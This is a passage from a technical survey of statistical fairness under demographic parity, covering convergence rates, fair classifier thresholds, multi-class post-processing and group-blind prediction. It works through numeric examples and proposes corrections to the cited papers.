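If the weights are proportional to group size, ñ = n. If the weights are equal and one of two groups has only 100 of 10,000 records, ñ is 200, so the guarantee for the maps is no better than it would be with 200 records.

### An example with composed functions

Suppose f* has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With d features, the ordinary minimax rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For β = 2 and d = 100, halving the error would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many records.

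Real problems often have more structure. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studies functions built in stages from components that each depend on only a few variables. For instance, pay might depend on a skill score and an experience score, each calculated from a few features. If the hardest stage has smoothness β and components with t inputs, the minimax rate is n^(−2β/(2β+t)), regardless of the number of features. Sparse deep networks achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors if training comes close enough to the best fit within the network class.

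Fukuchi combines this with maps of smoothness γ. About 2^j wavelets, which are localised wave-shaped functions, approximate such a map to a squared error of about 2^(−2γj), so a = 2γ and b = 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the fair minimax error is then of order

n^(−2β/(2β+t)) + n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)).

The paper gives the first exponent as β/(2β+t), without the 2 in the numerator. That must be a slip, because the theorem concerns squared error, and Schmidt-Hieber proves matching upper and lower bounds with 2β there. The corrected exponent also fits Fukuchi's remark that regression dominates for equally smooth functions when t > 1, whereas with the printed exponent it would dominate at t = 1 too.

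The table uses β = γ = 2. The values for 10,000 records leave out constants and logarithms, so only their relative size is informative.

| t | Regression term | Transport term | Regression at n = 10,000 | Transport at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.8) | n^(−0.8) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.8) | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

At t = 4, quadrupling the data halves the regression term and cuts the transport term to a third, so parity matters less as the sample grows. In general, parity adds nothing to the rate when γ > β/t. Maps that satisfy the slope limits have γ ≥ 1, so t > β should be enough, however irregular the maps are otherwise.

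Fukuchi presents the sum of the two terms as the exact rate, but the lower bound contains only the regression term. The upper and lower bounds therefore match, up to logarithmic factors, only when regression is at least as hard as estimating the maps, which leaves a gap when γ < β/t.

The example also does not strictly satisfy the assumptions. Schmidt-Hieber assumes normal noise, while Fukuchi assumes bounded outcomes. The class of composed functions also need not be convex, because the average of two such functions may not be a composition of the same form. This second problem is probably harmless, since functions of the same t features form a convex class, and regression over that class is just as hard.

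The upper bound also requires a base method that is minimax-optimal for the class at hand. For functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), Schmidt-Hieber shows that wavelet regression cannot converge faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)), while networks reach the t = 1 rate, n^(−2β/(2β+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Post-processing a wavelet fit would not recover the faster rate.

### Comparison with the 2020 bound

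The theorem bounds squared error, while the 2020 bound of Chzhen and colleagues is on average absolute error, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Fukuchi presents the theorem as an improvement on the 2020 bound, which can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2). But a squared error of n^(−0.8) guarantees only an absolute error of n^(−0.4), which shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). Linear regression with a few coefficients also has an absolute error of n^(−1/2), so the limit on the 2020 bound is barely a restriction. In the example with t = 4, both bounds give an absolute error of about n^(−1/4), provided the base method meets the 2020 condition that large errors are rare.

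The theorem's advances are its lower bound and its weaker assumptions. It requires only a bound on the base method's expected squared error, and it allows the densities to approach zero.

The transport term may also be larger than necessary. If the densities stay above a positive constant, ranking and averaging should estimate the maps to a squared error of order 1/n without smoothness assumptions. Regression error does not generally shrink faster than that, so parity would not slow the rate even at t = 1.

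### Limits in practice

Consistent fairness only requires fairness in the limit of infinite data, so a method can meet the definition and still be quite unfair with the data a company has. The disparity of Fukuchi's predictor depends on how well the maps fit. If their root mean squared error is e, each group's predictions are within a W2 distance of e/√w_min of a common distribution, where w_min is the smallest weight. At γ = 2, e shrinks like n^(−0.4) up to logarithms, but the constant is unknown. Ranking and averaging has an explicit bound on the KS distance for any data and any base model, which is much more useful to a company that has to document parity.

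The theorem covers only exact parity. Mixing f̂ with the fair predictor would give a good estimate of f_α*, but the estimate's unfairness could exceed the limit α · U(f*) in a finite sample, as in the linear model.

Computation is the other obstacle. Fukuchi acknowledges that minimising over congruent potentials may be difficult. Earlier work replaced the congruence condition with a penalty, but the rate applies only to the exact minimiser. The right level j also depends on γ, which is unknown in practice. For γ = 2 and 10,000 records, the theorem sets 2^j = 4, which gives only about four wavelets per map. The paper includes no experiments, so for now the theorem is better evidence for post-processing in general than for this algorithm.

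### Quantiles, robust losses and yes/no outcomes

Squared error suits predictions of an average. An insurer that wants a reserve large enough in 75% of cases needs a quantile, and data with extreme outliers call for a robust loss. Feng and colleagues' rule covers both cases, because it chooses the fair prediction at each rank that minimises the expected loss over the people at that rank in all groups. For the pinball loss, which penalises underprediction and overprediction at different rates, the best prediction is a quantile of those people's pooled outcomes. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, it is a robust average of the same outcomes.

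An earlier method for fair quantile regression finds the fair function closest to the fitted quantiles, which can give a different answer from the rule of Feng and colleagues. Suppose two groups are equally large, and outcomes at a certain rank are uniform between 20 and 40 in one group and between 40 and 60 in the other. The 75% quantiles are 35 and 55, so the closest fair prediction is 45, but only 62.5% of the pooled outcomes are below 45. The rule of Feng and colleagues gives 50, the 75% quantile of the pool.

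Their estimator fits a separate model to each group, then uses a second sample to convert each person's prediction to a rank within their group. It then fits one nondecreasing curve Q̂ to the outcomes of all groups, with rank as the only input. The prediction for a new person is the value of Q̂ at their estimated rank. Fitting the curve requires outcomes, unlike ranking and averaging, but it pools the data from all groups.

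Isotonic regression or non-decreasing splines can fit the curve. Isotonic regression averages neighbouring outcomes that are out of order, so with squared error, outcomes of 30, 28, 41 and 45 at increasing ranks become 29, 29, 41 and 45. As with ranking and averaging, parity depends on the accuracy of the ranks, not on the shape of the curve.

For the rate, let r be the root mean squared error of the group models, and let k ≥ 2 be the smoothness of the true curve. Feng and colleagues bound the distance to the best fair predictor in unsquared form. Squaring it gives an error of order

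(r² · log n)^((2k+1)/(2k+3)) or n^(−(2k+1)/(2k+3)), whichever is larger.

With k = 2, the exponent is 5/7. In the example with β = 2 and t = 4, r² is about n^(−0.5), so the bound is about n^(−0.36), compared with n^(−0.5) in Fukuchi's theorem. Halving the error then takes seven times as many records, rather than four times as many. At t = 1, the bound is n^(−0.57) instead of n^(−0.8).

The published exponent also seems slightly too large. Errors in the ranks move people along the curve, so the proof has to limit how much the slopes of two curves can differ when their heights are close. It bounds the difference in slopes by the difference in heights raised to the power (2k−1)/(2k+1). This bound fails for two curves that differ by a ripple ε^k · sin(x/ε) with small ε. Their heights differ by about ε^k and their slopes by about ε^(k−1), so the power can't exceed (k−1)/k. With that power, the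 same steps give an exponent of k/(k+1), which is 2/3 instead of 5/7 at k = 2. The bound at t = 4 becomes about n^(−0.33).

Feng and colleagues prove no lower bound. For squared error, their upper bound is probably not the best achievable, since Fukuchi's theorem gives a faster rate under its own assumptions. For the other losses, it is unclear whether the slow rate comes from the problem or the proof.

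The rate theorem also does not cover some of the paper's own applications. It requires a loss with a bounded second derivative, which the pinball loss lacks because of its kink. The fitted curve must be smooth, which excludes the step functions that isotonic regression produces. Finally, the theorem assumes that large errors in the group models are rare. If only the models' mean squared error is bounded, the exponent on r² halves.

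The experiments are still encouraging. On the Crime data, with four groups based on the predominant race in each community, Feng and colleagues predicted the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles over 100 random splits. Their method had a lower pinball loss than the earlier one and kept the KS distance low. They attribute this to minimising the right loss and estimating one shared curve, since separate curves can be unstable for small groups. They also predicted how many daily activities 12,766 older Americans needed help with, using marital status as the group, and again reported a good balance between accuracy and parity. All these tests used the same records for both steps, although the theory requires separate samples.

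### Rates under approximate parity

Wang and colleagues prove consistency and convergence rates for the relaxed problem in which each pair of groups may differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance. Their estimator trains f̂ on one sample and sorts its predictions within each group of a second, independent sample. It then chooses an adjusted quantile function for each group to minimise the expected loss while keeping each pair of groups within the chosen distance.

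The rates apply when there is a known formula for the expected loss from predicting q for a person whose f* is z. With squared error, for example, it is (z − q)² plus a term that doesn't depend on q. The rates also apply to the exact minimiser over all quantile functions, whereas the algorithm works on a grid of ranks. It alternates between a step that lowers the loss and a projection that brings the quantiles back within the tolerance and into order. When the formula is unknown, as is common with quantile losses, Wang and colleagues use the observed outcomes attached to the sorted predictions. The rates do not cover this version, which they offer as a computational substitute.

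## Optimal fair classifiers and their error rates

When the outcome is binary, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, the regression function f* is the probability of a positive outcome. A classifier turns this probability into a yes-or-no decision, and its error is the share of people for whom the decision and the outcome disagree. Without a fairness constraint, the best classifier outputs yes whenever f* is at least 1/2.

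### Parity for yes/no outputs

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and accepts a share a of group A and a share b of group B. Turning one group's outputs into the other's means moving a share |a − b| of them by a distance of 1, so W1 = |a − b| and W2 = √|a − b|. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and total variation distances are also |a − b|, so the choice of measure matters much less here than for salaries. For two groups, the unfairness is U = w_A · w_B · |a − b|. This is proportional to the gap, whereas the unfairness in regression is an average of squared gaps.

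### Cutting the fair prediction at 1/2

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) proved in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that the most accurate classifier under parity predicts the positive class if and only if the exactly fair optimum f0* is at least 1/2. The group weights must be the population shares, because the error rate weights everyone equally. The theorem also assumes that f* has a continuous distribution without gaps in each group.

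To prove this, first consider a single group. Accepting the people with the highest f* causes the fewest errors for a given number of acceptances. Parity requires accepting the same share of every group, so only the lowest accepted rank remains to be chosen. Accepting a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected error by 1 − 2f*. Averaged over the people at rank u in all groups, the change is 1 − 2Q(u), where Q is the quantile function of the barycenter. The optimal rule therefore accepts rank u when Q(u) ≥ 1/2, and Q(u) is the fair prediction for everyone at that rank.

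Each group has its own threshold on f*, equal to the value of f* at the group's lowest accepted rank. The weighted average of these thresholds is 1/2. With two groups, the smaller group's threshold moves further from 1/2. If that group makes up 20% of the population, its threshold moves four times as far as the majority's.

Suppose f* is uniform between 0 and 0.8 in group 1 and between 0.2 and 1 in group 2, and the groups are equally large. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 37.5% of group 1 and 62.5% of group 2. The fair prediction at rank u is 0.1 + 0.8u, which reaches 0.5 at the median. The optimal classifier under parity therefore accepts half of each group, with a threshold of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2. This changes the decision for one person in eight. Each changed decision raises the chance of an error by 10 percentage points on average, so the error rate rises by 1.25 points, from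 28.75% to 30%.

In general, the added error is

E|f* − 1/2| − E|f0* − 1/2|.

Gaucher and colleagues deduce that the added error is at most √U(f*). This bound is easy to estimate but can be loose. In the example it is 10 points, eight times the true added error. The added error can be zero even when f* is unfair. If f* is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 in one group and between 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, although a fair regression would have to change almost every prediction.

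To apply the result, one can threshold the output of Chzhen and colleagues' post-processing method at 1/2. Their bound on the expected KS distance then also bounds the classifier's expected acceptance gap.

### Other costs and the F-score

The same argument works when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default, so that lending pays only if f* is at least 0.8. Without a constraint, the lender in the example accepts nobody from group 1 and a quarter of group 2. Under parity, it accepts applicants whose f0* is at least 0.8. These are the top eighth of each group, and the thresholds on f* are 0.7 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2. The lender's profit per applicant halves, from 0.0625 to 0.031, and it loses an average of 0.25 on each loan to group 1.

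Gaucher and colleagues extend the result to ratios such as the F1 score, for which the optimal cut-off depends on the data. For the F1 score, the cut-off is the number θ that solves θ · P(Y = 1) = E[(f0* − θ)₊], where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. In the example, θ is about 0.36, so the classifier accepts 67% of each group. Its F1 score is 2θ, or 0.724, compared with 0.735 without the constraint.

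### Partial parity and where the regression law fails

If the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by up to δ, the optimal thresholds are 1/2 + t/(2w) for the group with the higher acceptance rate and 1/2 − t/(2w) for the other, where w is the share of the respective group and t is the smallest value that brings the gap down to δ. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves the corresponding result for combining several people's unreliable labels into one decision.

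| Allowed gap δ | Thresholds | Acceptance rates | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 0.50 and 0.50 | 37.5% and 62.5% | 0 |
| 12.5 points | 0.45 and 0.55 | 43.75% and 56.25% | 0.31 points |
| 10 points | 0.44 and 0.56 | 45% and 55% | 0.45 points |
| 5 points | 0.42 and 0.58 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 0.80 points |
| 0 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 50% and 50% | 1.25 points |

In regression, keeping a share α of the unfairness always adds (1 − √α)² of the risk that exact parity adds, or 8.6% when α = 1/2. In this table, halving the classifier's unfairness adds 25% of the error that exact parity adds. The fraction is (1 − α)² here only because f* is uniform near the thresholds.

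Squared error in regression counts every shift in a prediction in proportion to the shift's square, whereas a classifier's error changes only when someone crosses a threshold. The size of that change therefore depends on how many people are close to a threshold. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) shows a corresponding result for training, that the excess fairness-adjusted risk of a score depends only on whether its sign is correct relative to the adjusted boundary.

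Reducing the gap by one point raises the error by t points, whatever the distributions. Because t can only rise as the gap shrinks, halving the gap adds at most half as much error as closing it. It can add exactly half. Suppose nearly everybody has an f* close to 0.1 or 0.9, with 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 at the higher value. Each point taken off the gap then adds 0.4 points of error, so parity adds 16 points and halving the gap adds 8. If many people instead have an f* very close to 1/2, halving the gap adds almost no error.

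Cutting the partly fair regression f_α* at 1/2 is also not optimal in general, because the resulting thresholds need not average 1/2. The loss may be small, though. If f* is uniform between 0 and 0.6 in one group and between 0 and 1 in the other, cutting the midpoint of f* and f0* at 1/2 adds 0.579 percentage points of error, compared with 0.572 for the best classifier with the same gap.

### Several classes

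With three or more classes, f* is a list of probabilities that add up to one, so it no longer ranks people. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, solve this case for any number of groups. They treat each list as a point in a simplex (a triangle if there are three classes), where each corner stands for certainty about one class. Assigning class y to a person with probabilities s moves their point to the corner for y. This assignment is wrong with probability 1 − s_y, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of s and the corner.

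The least error for a given mix of classes is therefore half a W1 distance, and the least error under parity is

min_q Σ_s w_s · ½ W1(ν_s, q),

where ν_s is the distribution of f* in group s and q is a distribution on the corners. This resembles the barycenter problem in regression, but it uses W1 instead of squared W2 and confines the common distribution to the corners. It also gives the total error, not the increase, because even an unconstrained classifier has to move every point to a corner.

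If f* predicts every outcome perfectly, the W1 term becomes a total variation distance between class shares. In the earlier loan example, 80% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size would repay. Any common approval rate between 50% and 80% then gives the minimum error of 15%, so accuracy does not determine which rate the lender should choose.

The optimal fair classifier adds a group-specific offset to each class's probability and picks the class with the highest total. For example, an applicant with class probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would normally get the first class, but an offset of 0.08 on the second class alone would raise its total to 0.43 and change the decision to the second class. With two classes, the offsets reduce to one threshold per group.

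Xian and colleagues compute the offsets from unlabelled records. A linear program finds the best class shares and the transport plan for the sample, and a further step converts the plan into offsets that can be applied to new people. With J classes, the disparity exceeds the allowed level by at most √(J/n_s), up to constants and logarithms, where n_s is the size of the smallest group. If the plugged-in score f̂ is inaccurate, the added error is at most the average sum of absolute differences between f̂ and f*. Scores with many ties need a little random noise, like the jitter in regression.

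They tested the method on four datasets, including 1.6 million US income records and a set of biographies used to predict occupations. It reached lower disparity than FairProjection, the only other post-processing method they knew of that handles several groups and classes, and its advantage was largest with many classes. Some disparity remained in the tasks with the most groups and classes, which they attribute mainly to having too few records from minorities.

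*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) requires a multi-class classifier to satisfy differential privacy as well as parity. The paper's bound on disparity includes a term equal to the number of classes minus one, divided by the size of the smallest group. In *Set to Be Fair* (2025), the classifier returns a set of possible labels whose average size is limited, and parity requires each label to appear in the set equally often in every group.

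### Minimax rates with a limit on the gap

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, ask how fast the error of a learned classifier can approach the best error under the limit δ, for two groups. The ordinary excess error is a poor yardstick because an unfair classifier can beat the fair optimum. They therefore use

(error of the classifier) − (error of the fair optimum) + t · (gap − δ),

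which charges for extra disparity at the price t whenever the limit forces the thresholds to move. In the example with δ = 0, the unconstrained classifier has 1.25 points less error than the fair optimum. Its gap of 25 points costs 0.1 · 25 = 2.5 points, so its fairness-aware excess risk is +1.25 points.

They make three assumptions:

- In each group, f* has smoothness β as a function of d features.
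- The features have a density between two positive constants on a bounded region.
- The share of people whose f* is within ε of their group's threshold is of order ε^ρ. This is the margin condition. A uniform f* has ρ = 1, and a larger ρ means that fewer people are close to the threshold.

The paper gives the exponent in the lower half of the margin condition as 1/ρ. This must be a mistake, because the two halves would contradict each other for ρ > 1, and the stated rate follows only if both exponents are ρ.

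With ρβ ≤ d, the minimax rate when the limit binds is

n^(−(ρ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(ρ+1)/(2ρ)).

Both terms arise in the same way. If an estimated probability or threshold is off by e, the wrong decisions affect people whose probabilities are within about e of the threshold. These people make up about e^ρ of the population, and each wrong decision adds about e to the excess risk, so the total is about e^(ρ+1). The error in estimating f* is e = n^(−β/(2β+d)), as in ordinary classification. For the threshold, a sample determines the gap only to within about n^(−1/2), and moving the threshold by e changes the gap by about e^ρ, so e = n^(−1/(2ρ)).

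The threshold term dominates only if ρ > 1 + d/(2β). The values below are for β = 1, d = 4 and 10,000 records, and omit constants.

| ρ | Estimating f* | Estimating the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

Parity usually doesn't slow learning. It does when very few people are near the thresholds, because many different thresholds then give almost the same gap in the sample.

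The allowed gap δ determines whether the threshold term is present. It also sets the positions of the thresholds, which determine ρ, but it does not itself appear in the exponents. If the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, the rate is the ordinary one. The threshold term also vanishes if a block of people share the same f* and the gap jumps past δ when the threshold reaches them, because such a jump is easy to locate from a sample.

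Their post-processing algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, estimates f* separately in each group and then searches for the t at which the estimated gap equals δ, checking for jumps. It treats people whose estimates fall within a small offset of their threshold as ties and accepts them with a probability chosen to meet the limit. The algorithm can use any estimate of f*, and it attains the minimax rate with local polynomial regression.

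The gap can exceed δ by an amount of order n^(−1/2). In simulations with δ = 0, the average gap was 0.066 with 100 training records, 0.020 with 1,600 and 0.010 with 12,800. Sampling error in the acceptance rates alone would produce a gap of about 0.8/√n, or 0.080, 0.020 and 0.007.

On the Adult income data, with age, education and working hours as features and men and women as the groups, FairBayes-DDP+ was 80.8% accurate at δ = 0.14 and 79.1% accurate at δ = 0. Always predicting a low income would be about 76% accurate. Two other post-processing methods did about equally well at δ = 0, each with 79.0% accuracy and a gap below 0.01. Two in-processing methods still had gaps of 0.039 and 0.055. The comparison is imperfect because FairBayes-DDP+ used local polynomials, while the other methods started from neural networks.

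### Guaranteeing the limit in a finite sample

An employer with a legal limit of 10 points on the gap might not accept a method that exceeds it, even by an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, require the gap to be at most δ with probability at least 1 − η, for any distribution of the data. This matches the definition of a valid method in regression, except that the limit here is a fixed number instead of a fraction of an unknown one.

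The algorithm takes any existing score and chooses the smallest t for which the gap in the sample is at most δ − m. The safety margin m is of order √(log(1/η)/n) and does not depend on the distribution. The guarantee requires δ to be at least 2m when the classifier has access to group membership. Some condition like this is necessary because, if δ is much smaller than m, every method with this guarantee has a large excess error for some distributions. Under this standard, a method can therefore guarantee exact parity only if its classifier treats everybody alike.

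The published constants are far too large to use, since they require about 57 million records in each group for δ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest margin. When the classifier takes group membership as an input, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of about 3/√n for two groups of n records each, so about 3,500 records per group are enough for the same δ and confidence.

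Their bound on the excess error adds t · m to the error from estimating the score, because each point of safety margin lowers accuracy by about t points. In the example, aiming for a gap of 5 points to be sure of staying below 10 raises the added error from 0.45 to 0.80 points. The t · m term shrinks only like n^(−1/2), and it is larger than the error from estimating f* when f* is smooth and there are few features. With β = 2, d = 2 and ρ = 1, for instance, the estimation error is of order n^(−2/3), so the t · m term determines the rate.

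Hou and Zhang argue that the risk measure of Zeng and colleagues can understate the difficulty of fair classification because it gives credit for disparity below the limit. The classifier that aims for a 5-point disparity has 0.35 points more error than the best one at the 10-point limit, but the fairness-aware risk subtracts 0.06 · 5 = 0.30 points and leaves only 0.05. That credit may be reasonable for a company that values every reduction in disparity. For a company that only needs to comply with the limit, the ordinary excess error among compliant classifiers is the better measure. Hou and Zhang prove that their method is minimax optimal for that measure up to logarithmic factors, and their analysis includes classifiers without access to group membership.

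## Predicting without the group attribute

The rank formula and the group-specific thresholds both need each person's group at prediction time. A company may not have that information, and the law sometimes restricts its use.

### What the law restricts

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions that discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, either explicit or through a proxy. Disparate impact is the unjustified adverse effect of a rule that looks neutral. The paper notes that there is debate over whether using the group as a model input always counts as disparate treatment.

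The rules for employment tests are more specific. Under the U.S. Code (1995), an employer may act on the results of a professionally developed ability test if it is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by group, according to the Portland State University course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. The US Employment Service had been converting applicants' aptitude scores to percentiles within their own racial group, which is also the first step of the barycenter formula. An employer who applied that formula to hiring tests would therefore take a serious legal risk. The EU's 2004 directive on gender-neutral premiums creates a similar difficulty for insurers.

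A group-blind predictor depends on the features alone and does not explicitly use group membership. Its developers may still use the group during training.

### The best group-blind prediction

Let η(x) be the average outcome among people with features x, whatever their group. This is the most accurate group-blind prediction without a fairness constraint. If women and men with the same features have market salaries of 30 and 40 thousand, and there are equally many of each, η is 35 thousand for both. The predictions still show a disparity if the groups differ in their features.

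The rank formula can't remove it, because one person's features can correspond to different ranks in the two groups. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, solve the problem for two groups. Their solution uses a group signal,

d(x) = P(S = 1 | x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | x)/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' population shares. The signal is positive if features x are more common in group 1 and negative if they are more common in group 2. For equally large groups it lies between −2 and 2.

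Members of different groups with the same features get the same prediction, so they cancel out when we compare the groups' prediction distributions. This leaves a surplus of group 1 where d is positive and a surplus of group 2 where d is negative. Parity holds exactly when the predictions have the same distribution in both surpluses.

Finding the most accurate fair prediction is therefore again a barycenter problem, but with a different cost. To change the prediction for one person in a surplus, the predictor has to change it for everybody with the same features. Moving a prediction from η to y therefore costs (η − y)²/|d| per person in the surplus, which is more when the signal is weak. If the best plan pairs somebody with values η₁ and d₁ with somebody from the other surplus with values η₂ and d₂, both get

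(|d₂| · η₁ + |d₁| · η₂)/(|d₁| + |d₂|).

The prediction for the person with the stronger signal moves further. If the features include the group, |d| is 1/p_s and the formula gives the usual weighted average. Otherwise the cost of a pair is (η₁ − η₂)²/(|d₁| + |d₂|), matching by rank is no longer optimal in general, and there is no explicit solution. Divol and Gaucher prove that the optimum is unique if people with the same non-zero signal have no ties in η, and that it depends on a person's features only through η and d.

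Consider the salary example again, with two equally large groups and experience as the only feature that affects pay. Solving the transport problem gives these salaries, in thousands:

| Market salary | Share from group 1 | Signal d | Fair group-blind salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 100% | 2 | 30 to 45 |
| 30 to 40 | 60% | 0.4 | 32.1 to 42.9 |
| 40 to 60 | 0% | −2 | 30 to 45 |

Everyone with a market salary of 35 thousand now gets 37.5 thousand, whatever their group. The group-aware formula gave 43.75 thousand to people in one group and about 29.2 thousand to people in the other. But salaries now drop at each boundary. Somebody with a market salary just below 30 thousand gets almost 45 thousand, and somebody just above it gets about 32 thousand. The typical change in a salary is 9.8 thousand, compared with 7.6 thousand when the predictor can use the group. Paying everybody the same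 would make the typical change 10.5 thousand, so the predictor keeps very little of the market's information about experience.

### Reordering and proxies

Divol and Gaucher prove that some reordering within groups is unavoidable if η is unfair and no features determine a person's group with certainty. Suppose a fair group-blind predictor f kept everybody in the same order as η within each group. Then η would be a nondecreasing function of f in group 1, and also in group 2. The two functions would have to agree, because anybody's features could belong to either group. So η would be a single function of f, and since f has the same distribution in both groups, η would too. That contradicts the assumption that η is unfair. (A tie counts as a change of order here, so a constant prediction is no exception.)

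The optimum also depends on d, so it uses an estimate of each person's group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 job candidates in which past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without access to gender nearly equalised them by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men.

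*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic case, in which a model reaches parity by favouring applicants from sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction. This disadvantages applicants in male-dominated sub-fields such as machine learning, including the women. The paper warns that the resulting incentives could amplify the injustice the model is supposed to address.

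Lipton and colleagues also object that blindness can be a formality, because if the features determine the group, a group-blind model can reproduce any rule that uses the group. They see no reason for the law to treat that model more leniently. Developers also have an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. For the same acceptance rates in each group, a group-blind classifier is never more accurate than one with separate thresholds, because separate thresholds accept the most promising people in each group.

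A blind rule gives people with the same features the same result, which is easier to defend when applicants compare results. Lipton and colleagues grant that using the group only to design a rule in advance fits well with the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. But the salary table weakens the argument from equal treatment, since two people with almost the same experience can get salaries 13 thousand apart. Exact parity without the group is therefore hard to recommend when pay actually depends on a feature that differs between groups.

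### When regression and classification part ways

With group membership available, cutting the fair regression at a threshold gives the best fair classifier. Without it, this can fail. Divol and Gaucher show that the best group-blind classifier for a cut-off y accepts a person when

η(x) ≥ y + κ · d(x),

where κ is chosen to equalise the acceptance rates. The best fair regression yields all of these classifiers only if they are nested, meaning that nobody whom the classifier rejects at a low cut-off gets accepted at a higher one. In that case a person's fair prediction is the highest cut-off at which they are still accepted.

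A loan version of their counterexample has two equally large groups and four occupations.

| Occupation | Share of applicants | Share from group 1 | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 80% | 0.86 to 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 65% | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| C | 1/6 | 20% | 0.86 to 1 |
| D | 1/3 | 35% | 0 to 0.14 |

A lender with a cut-off of 0.43 would normally accept A, B and C, which is 77% of group 1 and 57% of group 2. The lender loses least in equalising these rates by refusing everybody in A. They are excellent borrowers, but their occupation is the strongest sign of group 1, so refusing them closes the gap with the fewest rejections. Half of each group then gets a loan. A stricter lender with a cut-off of 0.86 accepts A and C, which is a third of each group, and needs no correction. Applicants in A fail at the lower cut-off and pass at the higher one, so no single score can produce both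 decisions.

### Training with a penalty but without the group as a feature

The simplest practical approach is to use the group in the fairness penalty but not as a feature. Jiang and colleagues tested this variant of their W1-penalised logistic regression. The table compares the versions with and without the group as a feature on error at a cut-off of 0.5 and summed W1 disparity.

| Dataset | Error: group as feature | Error: group-blind | Disparity: group as feature | Disparity: group-blind |
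|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .199 | .230 | .044 | .023 |
| German Credit | .306 | .306 | .003 | .010 |
| Bank Marketing | .114 | .114 | .050 | .018 |
| Crime | .313 | .313 | .039 | .051 |

On German Credit and Crime, the models with and without the group attribute had probably both collapsed to a constant decision, and their identical errors on Bank Marketing suggest the same there. The identical errors on these three datasets therefore do not show that the group attribute can be dropped without losing accuracy. On Adult, the group-blind model halved the disparity but also came close to a constant decision. Comparing the two models at equal disparity would be more informative.

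### Post-processing with unlabelled data

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* adjusts an existing model for any number of groups. The method works as follows:

1. On labelled records that include the group, fit an estimate of η and a classifier that estimates the probability of each group given the features.
2. Choose a grid of possible predictions. For each person, the final predictor draws one grid value at random.
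3. Choose a tolerance ε. Each grid value v must be about equally common in every group, so its share in any group may differ from its share in the whole population by at most ε.
4. Make the probability of drawing v proportional to exp(β · [c_v(x) − (η(x) − v)²]). A large β concentrates the draw on the best few values. The adjustment c_v(x) is a sum over groups of m_vs · (1 − P(S = s | x)/p_s).
5. Start with every m_vs at zero, which gives an accurate but unfair prediction, and update the values by stochastic gradient descent, using one unlabelled record at a time.

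If group s receives v too often, the algorithm raises m_vs, which makes v less likely for people who probably belong to s. At this stage the algorithm needs only the features of the unlabelled records, and the company doesn't have to store those records.

With T unlabelled records and known η and group probabilities, the excess risk and the amount by which unfairness exceeds the tolerance both shrink like 1/√T, up to logarithms. Excess risk is measured against the best predictor whose distribution of predictions in each group is within KS distance ε/2 of its distribution over the whole population. The bound on the excess unfairness is proportional to σ, where σ² = Σ_s (1 − p_s)/p_s. For two groups, σ² is 2 if they are equally large and about 19 if one is 5% of the population, so the second case needs roughly ten times as many records for the same bound.

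The tolerance applies to each grid value separately, so small gaps can add up across the grid. With 201 values and ε = 1/256, the guarantee allows a KS distance of up to 0.39 between a group and the population, so it is worth measuring that distance directly.

An inaccurate estimate of η makes the predictions less accurate but doesn't affect the fairness bound. Errors in the estimated group probabilities add directly to that bound, and more unlabelled data can't compensate for them. By contrast, ranking and averaging with the group guarantees parity for any base model.

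On the Crime and law-school data, the method matched or outperformed the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues, whose runs took 13.5 hours. The base models were plain linear and logistic regression.

### Partial parity and newer experiments

Exact parity can require a much higher risk when the predictor can't use the group. Suppose salaries are uniform between 20 and 40 thousand in one field of work and between 30 and 60 thousand in another. Pay within a field doesn't depend on group, and 51% of group 1 and 49% of group 2 work in the lower-paid field, so the disparity between groups is tiny. A predictor that uses the group can reach parity with a risk of about 0.03. A group-blind predictor must give both fields the same distribution of predicted salaries, which results in a risk of 58.3.

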